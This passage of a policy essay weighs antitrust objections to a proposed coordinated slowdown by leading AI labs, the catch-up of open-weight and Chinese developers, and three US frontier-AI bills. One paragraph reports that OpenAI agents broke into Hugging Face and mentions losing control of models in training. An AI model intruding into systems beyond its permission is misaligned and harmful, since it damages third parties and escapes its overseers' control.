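Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories are in effect forming a cartel. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he argues that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology while protected by an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse.

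The strongest form of the objection is that even sincere leaders would naturally choose rules that suit their own methods and that they can afford. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $20 million a year. At its July revenue of $65 billion a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 percent. The leaders' authority would also decide which models count as frontier models and who may audit them. Under a broad antitrust exemption, a smaller company shut out by these decisions might have no way to challenge them in court.

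Dominant firms in other industries have used standards bodies against smaller competitors. In the early 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a new safety device for boilers. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the engineering society committee that interpreted the safety code. He helped prepare a question to the committee, and its chairman replied with a letter that cast doubt on the device. The manufacturer's salesmen then showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. Hydrolevel might have had no case under a broad antitrust exemption.

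One reply is that rules can be open to all. Hassabis's plan exempts start-ups, which answers the objection about cost, and an independent majority on the board would make it harder for the leaders to favour themselves. But the three companies haven't decided who may join their authority. They don't expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, so those developers might have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

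Another reply is that a few companies are easier to monitor than many. METR placed six people at Anthropic. Evaluating all five frontier developers in the same way would take 30 people, and evaluating 50 would take 300, more than this young profession could easily supply. This is a good reason to concentrate inspections on the leaders, but it doesn't justify having the leaders run the inspections.

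The objection is also weaker against a slowdown than against joint standards. When members of an ordinary cartel produce less, companies outside it gain because they can sell more at a higher price. If OpenAI and Anthropic held back their next models, Cohere would have time to catch up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers would lose, as the September plaintiffs allege. Cohere would lose only if the leaders' rules slowed it down too, so Gomez's objection depends on who writes the standards and whether they become compulsory.

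### The developers outside

A slowdown would also give Chinese companies and the makers of open-weight models, which aren't part of most of these promises, time to catch up. The six companies that signed the White House accord, all American, have given themselves until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Hassabis wants his tests to cover models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he hasn't explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. The founder of Zhipu, which makes open models, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers.

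These developers aren't far behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed model by about three months. The true lead is probably longer, because closed developers don't release some of their strongest models. Users can try to strip out an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it.

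Whether the leaders' restraint delays an open-weight model depends on how much its developer learns from them. Suppose a leading company could release a model in January, and an open-weight developer would match it three months later, in April. If the leader waits until March and the open-weight developer works independently, the open-weight model still arrives in April. If the open-weight developer has to study the leader's finished product, its model arrives in June. Developers evidently think this kind of copying matters, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined forces in the spring against Chinese attempts to replicate their work, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

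Restraint by the leading developers is least effective against misuse that requires only one unguarded model, such as getting help with a biological weapon. Strict filters at five companies protect the public mainly until a sixth releases an equally capable model without them. The delay can be valuable if others use it to prepare, as software companies could when Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos.

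Restraint by the leading companies helps more with dangers that arise inside them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and no promise from a Chinese developer would have stopped them. Losing control of a model during training and letting AI automate AI research before anyone can check its work are dangers of the same kind, and they should appear first where models are most capable. The leaders' safeguards also protect their own users from everyday failures such as bad medical advice, and the leaders have far more users than smaller companies do.

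### What binding rules would add

A law can cover companies that would never sign a voluntary commitment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main difference from the others |
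|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI draft would require by law what developers can't agree to do among themselves without antitrust risk. Felstead explains that if a statute obliged every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so they would have to count some of the harm to strangers as their own cost.

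Penalties could also change developers' incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the strict-or-loose game, a developer never gains more than 2 by being loose, so a fine of more than 2 would make strictness the better choice whatever its rival did. Neither developer would then have to trust the other. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than 4. Existing penalties are tiny in comparison. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in July.

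None of the three proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI draft has a Republican backer. OpenAI was already supporting the FRONTIER Act in September, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), but the revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, six times the open-weight lag Raschka measured. However, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

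An American law would also have limited reach abroad. The government could forbid American cloud companies from hosting a dangerous Chinese model, but it couldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded. Similar laws elsewhere would help. Australia announced in November that it would require independent evaluations and rapid incident reports from every frontier AI company operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A Chinese developer would then have a reason to accept inspection if it wanted American and Australian customers, but not if it gave its models away and sold nothing in either country.
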